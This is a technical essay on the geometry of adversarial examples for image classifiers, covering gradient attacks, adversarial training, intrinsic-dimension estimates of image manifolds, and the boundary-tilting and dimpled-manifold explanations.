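# Why adversarial examples lie so close to their inputs and look like random noise: the manifold assumption and orthogonality to the data manifold

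## What adversarial examples are and the two things that need explaining

An adversarial example is an input, most often a photograph, altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, though a person sees no relevant change. The classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. The adversarial perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. Two research groups independently reported the effect in 2013.

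*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits stored as 28 by 28 grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. It measured the size of a change as its root mean square per pixel, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2 / n}$ with $n = 784$. Adversarial changes of size 0.06 reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to zero, and changes of size 0.063 did the same to a small neural network. This was expected, because the search for each altered digit aimed at a wrong label. Surprisingly, much larger random noise did less harm. When Szegedy and colleagues added an independent random number with a standard deviation of 1 to every pixel, the change was about sixteen times as large and left the digits hardly readable to a person, yet accuracy was still 51 percent. Noise with a standard deviation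 of 0.1 or 0.3 barely lowered the accuracy of their small neural networks.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi drew the moral in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, slides he presented to a reading group in 2014: the structure of the noise matters, and not only its magnitude. (His slides give the random noise as 0.1, which would make the result stranger still. The paper has 1.)

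### Points, distances and boundaries

A digital image is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. That number, n, is 784 for MNIST, 3,072 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 150,528 for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label. The decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes, and an attack moves an image across it. The boundary has n − 1 dimensions, just as a wall across a three-dimensional room has two.

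Researchers mostly measure the size of a perturbation δ with one of two norms. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. When n is large, the same perturbation can look negligible in the L-infinity norm and much larger in the L2 norm. For example, shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L-infinity norm of about 0.031 but an L2 norm of about 1.7, because the L2 norm combines the shifts across all 3,072 values.

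### How an attack finds its perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest change r that would produce a chosen wrong label l, minimising $\|r\|_2$ subject to $f(x + r) = l$, with every pixel value staying between 0 and 1. That search is slow, and most faster methods rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an image x whose correct label is y. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss on fixed images, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each of the n pixel values rises, and it takes little more computation than the gradient used in training.

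Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Every pixel value changes by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. In the paper's best-known picture, Google's image network GoogLeNet labels a panda a gibbon when ε = 0.007, the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can record.

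Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, each of size α, and after each one pulls the result back inside the permitted range:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here S is the set of permitted perturbations, for instance all those with an L-infinity norm of at most ε, and Π replaces a point outside the permitted range with the nearest point inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD is about as strong as an attack can get if it uses only gradients. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around a single image and found that it reached nearly the same loss each time. However, pairs of end points lay about as far apart as random points in the permitted range, at angles close to 90 degrees. So an image has many distinct adversarial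 examples around it, in very different directions.

### Adversarial training, and where robustness stands in 2026

Mądry and colleagues also gave the standard defence its usual form. Adversarial training means training on perturbed inputs with their correct labels, and they wrote it as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

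The inner part searches for the worst permitted perturbation of each image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the error it causes. The result is a "robust" network, and its robust accuracy is the share of test images it still labels correctly under attack. Replacing the inner search with random noise works poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on randomly perturbed digits, the error rate on FGSM examples stayed between 86 and 90 percent. Training on FGSM examples reduced it from 89.4 to 17.9 percent.

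The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 46 percent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 186 networks on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust networks. The top CIFAR-10 entry classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28 percent under attack with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the corresponding figures are 78.80 and 62.12 percent. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5 percent on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 91.0 percent on unaltered ImageNet images, so robust networks are still less accurate on unaltered images. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, which suggests that either progress or interest has slowed.

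Even the robust networks draw their boundaries in different places from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used a generative model (a network that produces new images from a short list of numbers) to make 1,008 images, each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers labeled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people on 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the images made with it. Two classifiers that disagree on every image must average 50 percent between them, so these figures mainly show that none of the four matched people much better than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. They agreed with participants 67.3 percent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time.

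### Why so near, and why static?

The first puzzle is why adversarial examples lie so close to their inputs. A photograph of a cat differs from a photograph of a dog at almost every pixel, so the two should be far apart in pixel space. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) by finding the closest pair of training images with different labels in each of four datasets, after removing a few duplicates and very noisy images.

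| Collection | Usual attack size (L-infinity) | Closest pair with different labels (L-infinity) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Halving the last column gives a fairer comparison, since a sensible boundary would run about midway between two images. For the closest pair in CIFAR-10, that would leave a margin of 0.106 on each side. Ordinary networks have much smaller margins. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked a small CIFAR-10 network trained in the ordinary way. When the attack could change each value by only 1/255, or 0.004, the network failed on 60 percent of test images, counting those it already got wrong. At 4/255 it failed on 99 percent. Larger networks are no safer. Salvatore,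 Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report one with 94.78 percent accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and a robust accuracy of zero at 8/255.

The boundary does not have to be so close to the images in these collections. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and that a classifier gives each point the label of the nearest real image. If you move an image by less than r, it is still more than r from every image of any other class, by the triangle inequality, so its label stays correct. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this. They acknowledge that the proof needs the complete set of images in each class, while the measurements come from samples, so some images of different classes may be closer together than the measurements show.

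How puzzling this is also depends on how distance is measured. On MNIST, the distortion of 0.063 in the 2013 experiment is an L2 length of about 1.8. Risse and colleagues found that the L2 distance from a digit to the nearest one with a different label runs from 3.03 to 10.18, so the midpoint is between 1.5 and 5.1 away. The network's boundary was therefore about where it should be for a few digits and too close for most, though not drastically. The gap is much larger for colour photographs measured in L-infinity. Why does nearly every image have a point right beside it that the network assigns to another class, when real images of that class are far away?

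The second puzzle is why the perturbation doesn't look like the class it makes the classifier predict. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) gives the example of an attack that makes a classifier label a picture of a cat as guacamole. A step towards images of guacamole should make the picture slightly green and mushy, but the perturbation usually looks like faint, featureless static.

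Even a linear classifier can have adversarial perturbations that look like noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, to tell 3s from 7s. For such a model, the FGSM perturbation is exactly the most damaging one of its L-infinity size. It is the sign of each weight multiplied by ε or −ε, depending on the digit. With ε = 0.25, the perturbation raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent, yet a person cannot readily see anything in it related to 3s or 7s. Some of the noisy appearance comes from taking signs, which changes each pixel by the same amount whether its weight is weak or strong.

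### A sheet of paper in a room

Several of the proposed answers start from where real images lie in the space of all possible pixel values. A gently bent sheet of paper hanging in a room illustrates the geometry. The room has three dimensions and the sheet has two, since two numbers are enough to specify a position on it. The sheet is a manifold, a shape that looks flat if one zooms in far enough at any point. At each point, the tangent directions run along the paper, and the normal direction points straight out of it. The codimension is the number of independent directions that leave the sheet, which is three minus two, or one. A thread in the same room has one tangent direction and codimension two.

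Random pixel values almost never make a photograph, so real images must fill very little of the space of possible pixel values. The k-manifold assumption is that real images lie on or near a smooth k-dimensional surface in this n-dimensional space, with k much smaller than n. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072, so if k were 20, each point on the surface would have 20 independent directions along the surface and 3,052 leading off it.

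Any small perturbation then splits into an on-manifold part, which turns one plausible image into another, and an off-manifold part, which leads to images that a camera would not produce. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* proves that a classifier can withstand each kind of perturbation on its own and still fail when the two are combined.

### The candidate answers

The first guess came from Szegedy and colleagues, who thought adversarial examples might sit in low-probability "pockets" that ordinary test images almost never hit. More than a decade later Salvatore and colleagues still call the geometric reasons mysterious. The main candidates now are these:

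- The decision boundary runs close alongside the image manifold, so the shortest way across is almost straight off it. This is the view of Shamir and colleagues, and *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes an older relative in which the boundary lies close to the data but slightly tilted.
- High codimension is itself the trouble, because so many directions lead off the manifold, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argued in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*.
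- Training leaves a network sensitive in directions in which the data never vary. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) study this for data on a flat subspace.
- High dimension is enough without any manifold, either because thousands of tiny changes add up in a nearly linear model, which was Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, or because even a low error rate puts some error close to every point.
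- The apparent noise is made of non-robust features, patterns that truly predict the class but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.
- Each class, as the network defines it, takes up far too many dimensions (about 3,060 of the 3,072 in CIFAR-10, by Salvatore and colleagues' estimate), so every image has every class nearby.

More than one of these explanations could be right. Shamir and colleagues, for instance, say their account need not contradict the one based on non-robust features.

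## Do images lie on a k-dimensional manifold, and how large is k?

Researchers disagree about whether images lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) call the idea controversial in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, but give evidence for it. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) say in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the debate is still open. The idea also has three versions with different implications.

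### Exactly on a surface, near one, or one surface per class

In the strong version, every real image lies exactly on a smooth k-dimensional surface, so even a tiny step off the surface leads to an image with no chance of occurring. No rule constrains the pixels of a photograph this exactly, but some other data do behave this way. *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics* (2026) studies the joint angles that a robot arm can take while it obeys a constraint. Each constrained quantity removes one dimension, so an arm with seven joints and three constrained quantities has a four-dimensional surface of permitted positions.

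In the weak version of the manifold assumption, images only have to lie near a k-dimensional surface. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) represents an observed image as a point on the surface plus a random noise vector. Anyone using this version has to specify how close to the surface images must be, and k may depend on the distance they choose.

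The class-wise version gives each class its own manifold. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, describe the data as a union of manifolds that do not touch, each with its own dimension. In their example, you can gradually reshape any handwritten 2 into any other 2 so that it stays a 2 throughout, but on the way from a 2 to an 8 you pass through shapes that are neither. They also expect an 8 to need more numbers to describe it than a 1. This version implies that there are gaps between classes, and a decision boundary could pass through them without touching any real image.

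The usual argument for the assumption, which Pope and colleagues take from a textbook by Ian Goodfellow and others, is that natural images are rare among random arrays of pixels and that small changes in brightness or contrast turn one natural image into another. Rarity alone doesn't show that images have fewer than n dimensions, because a set can be extremely rare and still have all n. For example, halving the radius of a solid n-dimensional ball divides its volume by $2^n$ without reducing its dimension.

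Pope and colleagues give a better argument, based on how many training pictures a classifier needs. They generated pictures of two dog breeds from latent codes with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free entries, and the classifier needed more training pictures when the codes had more free entries. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side had little effect on how many it needed. Networks learn to classify real photographs from a few hundred or a few thousand examples per class, which would be surprising if k were close to n.

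### Four ways to estimate k

Dimension describes how quickly the amount of data grows with distance. On a k-dimensional surface, doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies the data inside it by about $2^k$. Schulte and Rügamer give the exact definition, in which $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the share of the data within distance r of x:

$$k(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

For stored images, this limit is zero, because pixel values come in 256 steps and so there are only finitely many possible images. Any useful estimate of k must therefore be made at a particular scale, and the methods below work at different scales.

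The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the covariance matrix, which give the variance of the data along n perpendicular directions:

$$k_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is m. If one eigenvalue is 100 and a hundred others are 1, the ratio is about 4, although the data vary in 101 directions. Photographs are more like the second case, because broad, smooth patterns account for most of their variance. The ratio can also be far too high, because a curved surface can extend in many more directions than its own dimension. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, use the curve $(\sin t, \sin 2t, \ldots, \sin 100t)$ as a test. A curve is one-dimensional, so k is 1, but over a full period the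 100 coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio is 100.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator copes with bending, because it only looks at each point's surroundings. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from an image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the collection. If the data are spread evenly at that scale, then

$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-k}$$

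In one dimension, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points. In 20 dimensions this happens about once in a million points, and the median ratio is only 1.035. To estimate k, Salvatore and colleagues sort the N observed ratios. Let $a_i$ be the logarithm of the i-th smallest ratio, and let $b_i = -\log(1 - i/N)$. The law above predicts that $b_i$ is about $k a_i$, so k is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the origin:

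$$\hat{k} = \frac{\sum_{i<N} a_i b_i}{\sum_{i<N} a_i^2}$$

Pope and colleagues mainly use a relative of this method that takes m neighbours, where $T_j(x)$ is the distance from x to its j-th nearest:

$$\hat{k}_m = \left[\frac{1}{N(m-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{m-1} \log \frac{T_m(x_i)}{T_j(x_i)}\right]^{-1}$$

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder $e$ maps an image $x$ to $k$ numbers, the decoder $g$ rebuilds the image from them, and training minimises the average of $\|x - g(e(x))\|_2^2$. The decoder's outputs form a surface of at most $k$ dimensions. The researcher chooses $k$ in advance, so it estimates the dimension of the image manifold only if they try several values and look for the point where the error stops falling.

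Stanczuk and colleagues get their estimate from a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise. To do so it learns the score, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, the direction in which a slightly noisy image becomes more probable fastest. They prove that, as the noise shrinks, the score near a manifold points straight back to it, at right angles to the surface. This gives a recipe: add a little random noise to one image 4n times, compute the score at each noisy copy, and stack the results in a matrix. Its singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \ldots$ are large for off-manifold directions and nearly zero for on-manifold ones, so the biggest drop marks the codimension:

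$$\hat{k}(x) = n - \arg\max_i \,(s_i - s_{i+1})$$

The proof assumes the strong version of the manifold assumption, a perfectly learned score, and noise that approaches zero. In a test on spheres, the method still worked for points that lay slightly off the surface.

### Why the numbers differ

| Method | Images used | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio (Salvatore and colleagues) | One class | – | about 10 | about 20 |
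| Two nearest neighbours (Salvatore and colleagues) | One class | – | about 20 | – |
| Two nearest neighbours (Pope and colleagues) | All classes | 15 | 11 | – |
| 3 to 20 neighbours (Pope and colleagues) | All classes | 7–13 | 13–26 | 26–43 |
| Autoencoder latent size (Shamir and colleagues) | All of MNIST, otherwise two classes | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Diffusion model (Stanczuk and colleagues) | Each digit | 66–152 | – | – |

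Every figure is well below n, but the ImageNet figures differ by a factor of more than 100. Part of the difference comes from how the figures were obtained. Shamir and colleagues picked the size 3,584, and they say it may be too high. The 20 is a participation ratio, which gives little weight to directions with small variance.

The number of images that neighbour-based estimates need grows exponentially with k, and with too few images the estimates come out low. Pope and colleagues show this with BigGAN, a generative model whose latent code has 128 entries. When only 10 entries could vary, the estimates for pictures of one dog breed settled near 10. When all 128 could vary, the estimates from 10,000 pictures were between 20 and 32, almost the same as with 64. The number of varying entries is only an upper limit on the true dimension, so part of the gap may be because the true dimension is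 below 128. Stanczuk and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by using simple pictures with exactly 100 degrees of freedom. Neighbour-based estimates were between 34 and 40, while the diffusion method gave 98 and 100. Salvatore and colleagues think their samples are large enough for natural images, but I would treat 20 as a minimum for k.

Sample size can't fully explain the gap between the MNIST estimates. In the tests with known answers, neighbour-based methods estimated a true dimension of 20 as 14 to 16, so their figure of 13 or 14 for MNIST suggests a k just under 20. The diffusion method gives 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, probably because it measures at a finer scale. A digit's nearest neighbours are quite far away, and at that distance the fine details of a stroke hardly count, while the diffusion model works with noise as small as 0.009 per pixel. When Stanczuk and colleagues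 trained autoencoders of many sizes, the error was still falling steeply at a latent size of 14 and levelled off near their own diffusion estimate. Adversarial perturbations are also small, so the diffusion estimate is probably more relevant to them.

If so, the latent size of 16 that Shamir and colleagues use for MNIST is too small, and real digits should lie some way off the learned surface. They do lie off it, with an average L2 distance of 2.1 between an image and its reconstruction. The average is 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.76 on ImageNet. If the mean squared errors in the same paper are averages per pixel value, they imply smaller distances of about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9. On either set of figures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images are farther from the learned surface than from their adversarial examples, which were on average about 0.3 and 0.15 away.

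Pooling the classes should matter less. Schulte and Rügamer note that a union of manifolds has the dimension of its highest-dimensional member, so a local estimate should hardly change, although a participation ratio also reflects the differences between class averages. Yet the two-nearest-neighbour estimate for CIFAR-10 is 11 for all classes together and about 20 for one class. Near-duplicate photographs may explain this, since a very small $r_1$ produces a large ratio, which lowers the estimated dimension.

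Even comparisons between dimension estimates can mislead. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the dimension of a dataset cannot rise as it passes through the layers of an ordinary network, but neighbour-based estimates of it regularly rise in the early layers.

Some of this uncertainty about k matters little for the geometry of adversarial examples. Whether k is 10 or 128 for CIFAR-10, at least 2,944 of the 3,072 dimensions are orthogonal to the manifold. The value of k matters much more for judging whether a perturbation is closer to orthogonal than a random one would be.

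### Noise, uneven dimension and classes that touch

Camera sensors add a small random error to every pixel, so real photographs spread out in all n dimensions, which refutes the strong version. The weak version still holds if the spread off the surface is much smaller than the spread along it. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (Saito and Matsubara, 2025) describes that pattern in diffusion models. It examines the Jacobian of the score, the matrix of how the score changes with each pixel value. On an exact manifold, some of its singular values would be zero. For real data none are zero, but a sharp gap separates the large ones from the small ones.

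Neighbour-based estimates can be low even for a dataset that fills most of the space, so a low estimate doesn't refute the noise objection. When Pope and colleagues added random noise with 2,560 dimensions to CIFAR-10, their estimate rose only to between 136 and 197.

Noise can have a large total length but a tiny component in any one direction. Rounding to 8 bits gives each pixel value an error of about 0.0011, which adds up to an L2 length of 0.44 over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture. That is longer than the average adversarial perturbation, which has a length of 0.15. But the rounding error is spread over all n directions, while the perturbation lies along a single direction and moves the image more than a hundred times as far in that direction as rounding typically does. An adversarial example can therefore be well outside the data in that direction even though rounding moves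 the image farther overall.

Another objection is that k need not be the same everywhere. Brown and colleagues estimated k for each class and found that it varied widely between classes in five of six datasets, all but SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. Their neighbour-based method underestimates k, but the diffusion estimates for MNIST also vary by digit. The natural reply is to define k at each image instead of for the whole dataset. The diffusion method can estimate k this way. On a mixture of a 10-dimensional and a 30-dimensional sphere, it returned 10 and 31.

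Separate classes make the manifold hard to learn with a generative model. Most such models apply a continuous function to a random latent code drawn from a connected set. The outputs are then connected too, so if the real classes are not, the model must also produce images in between. Jang and colleagues prove a version of this for noisy data. If the codes come from fewer Gaussians than there are classes, and the classes are far enough apart relative to the noise, the generator gives substantial probability to some points where real data almost never occur.

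They tested the consequences on three sets of curves in the plane. They pushed points off their curves and looked for the nearest point the generator could produce. Giving the generator one latent cloud per class reduced the average error to between 23 and 29 percent of its former size. So the remedy works in two dimensions if you know the number of separate pieces.

Brown and colleagues used the same limitation to test whether image classes are separate. If they are, one generator per class should do better than a single generator with the same computing budget. They scored the results by FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, where lower is better. Using a generator for each class improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10, while splitting the images at random made it worse. But on SVHN a random split did slightly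 better than a split by class, and on CIFAR-100, which has few images per class, the class split did much worse than a single generator.

There is good reason to doubt that the gaps are complete, because a handwritten 7 gradually becomes a 1 as its top bar gets shorter, with no obvious point at which it stops being a digit. Better scores for separate generators don't rule out a connection between the two classes, because a thin region of rare, ambiguous digits would be nearly as hard for a single generator to reproduce as a gap. In that region, even a perfect classifier would have its boundary right next to real images. But this can't explain most adversarial examples, because a person shown a typical one has no doubt about its class.

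## The view that the decision boundary runs close alongside the image manifold

If images lie near a k-dimensional surface, training fixes where the decision boundary crosses that surface but hardly constrains where the boundary goes in the rest of the n-dimensional space. Suppose the surface is a sheet of paper, with cats to the left of a line and dogs to the right. A wall standing upright on the line classifies every point on the paper correctly. So does a wall that meets the paper along the same line but leans so far left that it almost lies flat. But a cat some way from the line then has the leaning wall just above it, and a short step straight up takes it through the wall, where it is classified as a dog.

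### How far a boundary can lean

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, worked out this geometry for linear classifiers. Suppose each data point has two coordinates: u, which separates the classes, and z, which barely varies. A classifier whose boundary leans by an angle θ gives each point the score

$$s(u, z) = u\cos\theta + z\sin\theta$$

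and labels it by the sign of the score. The size of the score is also the point's distance from the boundary.

If $z$ is zero for all the data, the score is just $u\cos\theta$. The cosine is positive for every $\theta$ below 90 degrees, so tilting the boundary changes no labels, but it shrinks each point's distance to the boundary from $|u|$ to $|u|\cos\theta$. The shortest perturbation that crosses the boundary points along $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so it turns away from the data as the boundary tilts. At 81 degrees, each point is 6.4 times as close to the boundary as it was at 0 degrees, and the shortest perturbation is only 9 degrees from perpendicular to the data.

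Real data vary at least a little in most directions. If u and z are independent and normally distributed with variances $v_u$ and $v_z$, then leaning the boundary from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the labels of this share of the points:

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_u}}\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_u}}\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

Tanay and Griffin take $v_u = 1$ and $v_z = 10^{-6}$ and tilt the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees, which changes 0.2 percent of the labels. By the same formula, tilting it to 89 degrees would change 1.8 percent and reduce the boundary's distance to about 1/57 of what it was at 9 degrees. The boundary can come only as close as the spread of the data along z before it starts to cut through the data.

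This shows that an accurate classifier can have a badly leaning boundary, but doesn't explain why training would produce one. Tanay and Griffin attribute the lean to overfitting. They created two classes of 100 by 100 pixel images, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. A support vector machine (a linear classifier that maximises the gap between two classes) learned to ignore the left half. They then replaced 5 percent of the images with pure noise. With regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, the boundary leaned by only 3 degrees. Without it, the boundary leaned by 87 degrees to fit every noise image, and barely visible static was enough to change the classifier's labels.

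The same thing happened with real digits. Tanay and Griffin trained the classifier to tell 3s from 7s at seven strengths of regularisation, and measured the angle between each boundary and the one midway between the average 3 and the average 7. The angle rose from about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation to about 83 with the weakest. Test error was lowest at intermediate strengths. At the three weakest settings, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the weights began to look like random noise. A linear classifier's weights give the direction of the shortest adversarial perturbation, so here the perturbations looked like noise because the classifier had fitted the last few difficult digits using pixel patterns that hardly vary across the images.

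Rescaling the data can make this far worse. When Tanay and Griffin stretched every direction to equal variance before training, the classifier still misclassified only 1.5 percent of test digits, but a change of length around $10^{-18}$ could flip its answer. Numerical error had left a tiny amount of variance in directions that should have had none, and the stretching magnified it.

Tanay and Griffin conjectured that deep networks have adversarial examples for the same reason, but they ran no experiments on them. In their digit experiments without rescaling, the boundary never leaned along directions in which the digits don't vary at all, because those directions can't help fit the data.

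### Being right in a tube

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell start from the fact that a classifier robust to every perturbation of L2 length up to ε must be right at every point within ε of the manifold. These points form a tube around a thread and a slab around a sheet of paper, but both shapes are called tubes. The tube has n dimensions, however small k is.

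The training images all lie on the manifold. Adversarial training extends each of them to, at best, a ball of radius ε in which the classifier is right. How much of the tube do these balls fill? For N training points on a manifold M, and an ε small enough that the tube doesn't run into itself, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that

$$\frac{\text{volume of the balls}}{\text{volume of the tube}} \le \frac{\pi^{k/2}\,\Gamma\left(\frac{n-k}{2}+1\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{n}{2}+1\right)} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon^k N}{\mathrm{vol}_k(M)}$$

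Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and $\mathrm{vol}_k(M)$ is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold (its length if k is 1, its area if k is 2). The proof compares the total volume of the balls with the volume of the tube. The balls' total volume is at most N times that of one n-dimensional ball. The tube's volume is at least $\mathrm{vol}_k(M)$ times that of an (n − k)-dimensional ball, because one such ball sticks out of the manifold at each point.

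For a flat sheet (k = 2) with training points on a square grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the sheet, the bound simplifies to π/n. The balls fill at most 31 percent of the tube when n is 10, 0.4 percent when n is 784 and 0.1 percent when n is 3,072, even though they cover all of the sheet in each case. When k is 20 and n is 3,072, the balls around a grid that covers the manifold fill at most about $10^{-20}$ of the tube.

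The reason is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional tube is near its outer edge. With k at 2 and n at 3,072, more than half of it is farther than 0.9997ε from the sheet. At that distance, by Pythagoras, a ball of radius ε centered on a training image extends less than 0.025ε parallel to the sheet, so it contains a point there only if the image lies almost directly below that point.

However, the bound concerns coverage, and a classifier can be right at points that no ball covers. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which applies the rule from Yang and colleagues' proof to the training images. Suppose the two classes lie on parallel flat sheets 2 apart, and every point of a sheet is within δ of a training point on that sheet. A perturbed point at height ε above its own sheet is then at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2 + \delta^2}$ from a training point of its own class and at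 least 2 − ε from any training point of the other class. The classifier therefore labels it correctly whenever $\delta < 2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$, a condition that does not involve n.

Experiments on artificial data agree with this. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3 and 1,000 training points on each, embedded in spaces of more and more dimensions. The networks became steadily easier to attack as the number of dimensions grew, while a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled the same perturbed points almost perfectly. On two parallel sheets, adversarial training helped more when they raised the number of training points from 450 to 1,682 and then 6,498, but the network trained on the most points was still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with far fewer. High codimension therefore makes errors near the data possible, but whether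 a classifier makes them depends on how it learns.

High codimension can't by itself explain why perturbations look like noise. An attack designed for nearest-neighbour classifiers fools them on MNIST, but the altered digits begin to look like digits of the new class, even though the images and the codimension are the same as for a neural network.

Ordinary training might stop short of a robust boundary because it is easier to classify points correctly on the manifold than throughout the tube around it. In two dimensions, the boundary of a standard network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) is a chain of straight segments. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, three segments are enough to separate the circles of radius 1 and 3. Withstanding perturbations of length 0.9 takes eight, and the number grows without limit as the length approaches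 1.

### The dimpled manifold

Shamir and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a deep network might form a boundary alongside the manifold. They picture a flat sheet at half height in a cube, with clusters of red and blue training points on it in a chessboard pattern. In their dimpled manifold model, the boundary lies almost flat along the entire sheet, dipping slightly below each red cluster and rising slightly above each blue one, so that points above the boundary count as red and points below it as blue. A boundary made of upright walls between the colours would need many sharp folds.

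According to the model, training has two phases. In a fast "clinging" phase, the boundary moves from its random starting position to the manifold. In a slower "dimpling" phase, it bends around the clusters until each cluster is on the correct side.

Shamir and colleagues compare the boundary to a thin metal sheet under a hammer. Suppose the boundary starts well above part of the manifold, so that the network labels every point there blue. The blue points are already classified correctly and have little effect, but the red points are misclassified, so each training step pulls the boundary down towards them. Where the boundary starts below the manifold, the blue points pull it up. Most training steps therefore move the boundary towards the manifold, after which only small local corrections remain. These corrections can be shallow if the network's confidence changes steeply across the boundary,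 because a point only slightly on the correct side then gets a confident label.

Such a boundary crosses the manifold at a low angle between neighbouring red and blue clusters. Shamir and colleagues say this is the tilting that Tanay and Griffin described, seen close up.

They tested this view on two networks whose decision boundaries could be drawn. One learned to label points on a straight line in the plane, and the other learned to label points on a flat sheet in three dimensions. Each had a single hidden layer of 4,000 ReLU units and trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. In both cases the boundary came very close to the data within a few epochs and then bent gently to fit the labels.

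*A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* reports a similar experiment, with two classes on a flat sheet separated by a sine curve. An ordinary network did not learn a boundary perpendicular to the sheet, and only a network trained on perturbations perpendicular to the sheet came close. This supports the claim that ordinary training leaves the boundary tilted, though a boundary can tilt a good deal without staying close to the whole sheet.

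Overfitting can't explain the toy results, though it did explain why Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers lean. The line and the sheet are perfectly flat, so a boundary that leans off them fits the labels no better. The steep change in confidence across the sheet must have another cause, possibly the network's random starting weights, which Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi analyse.

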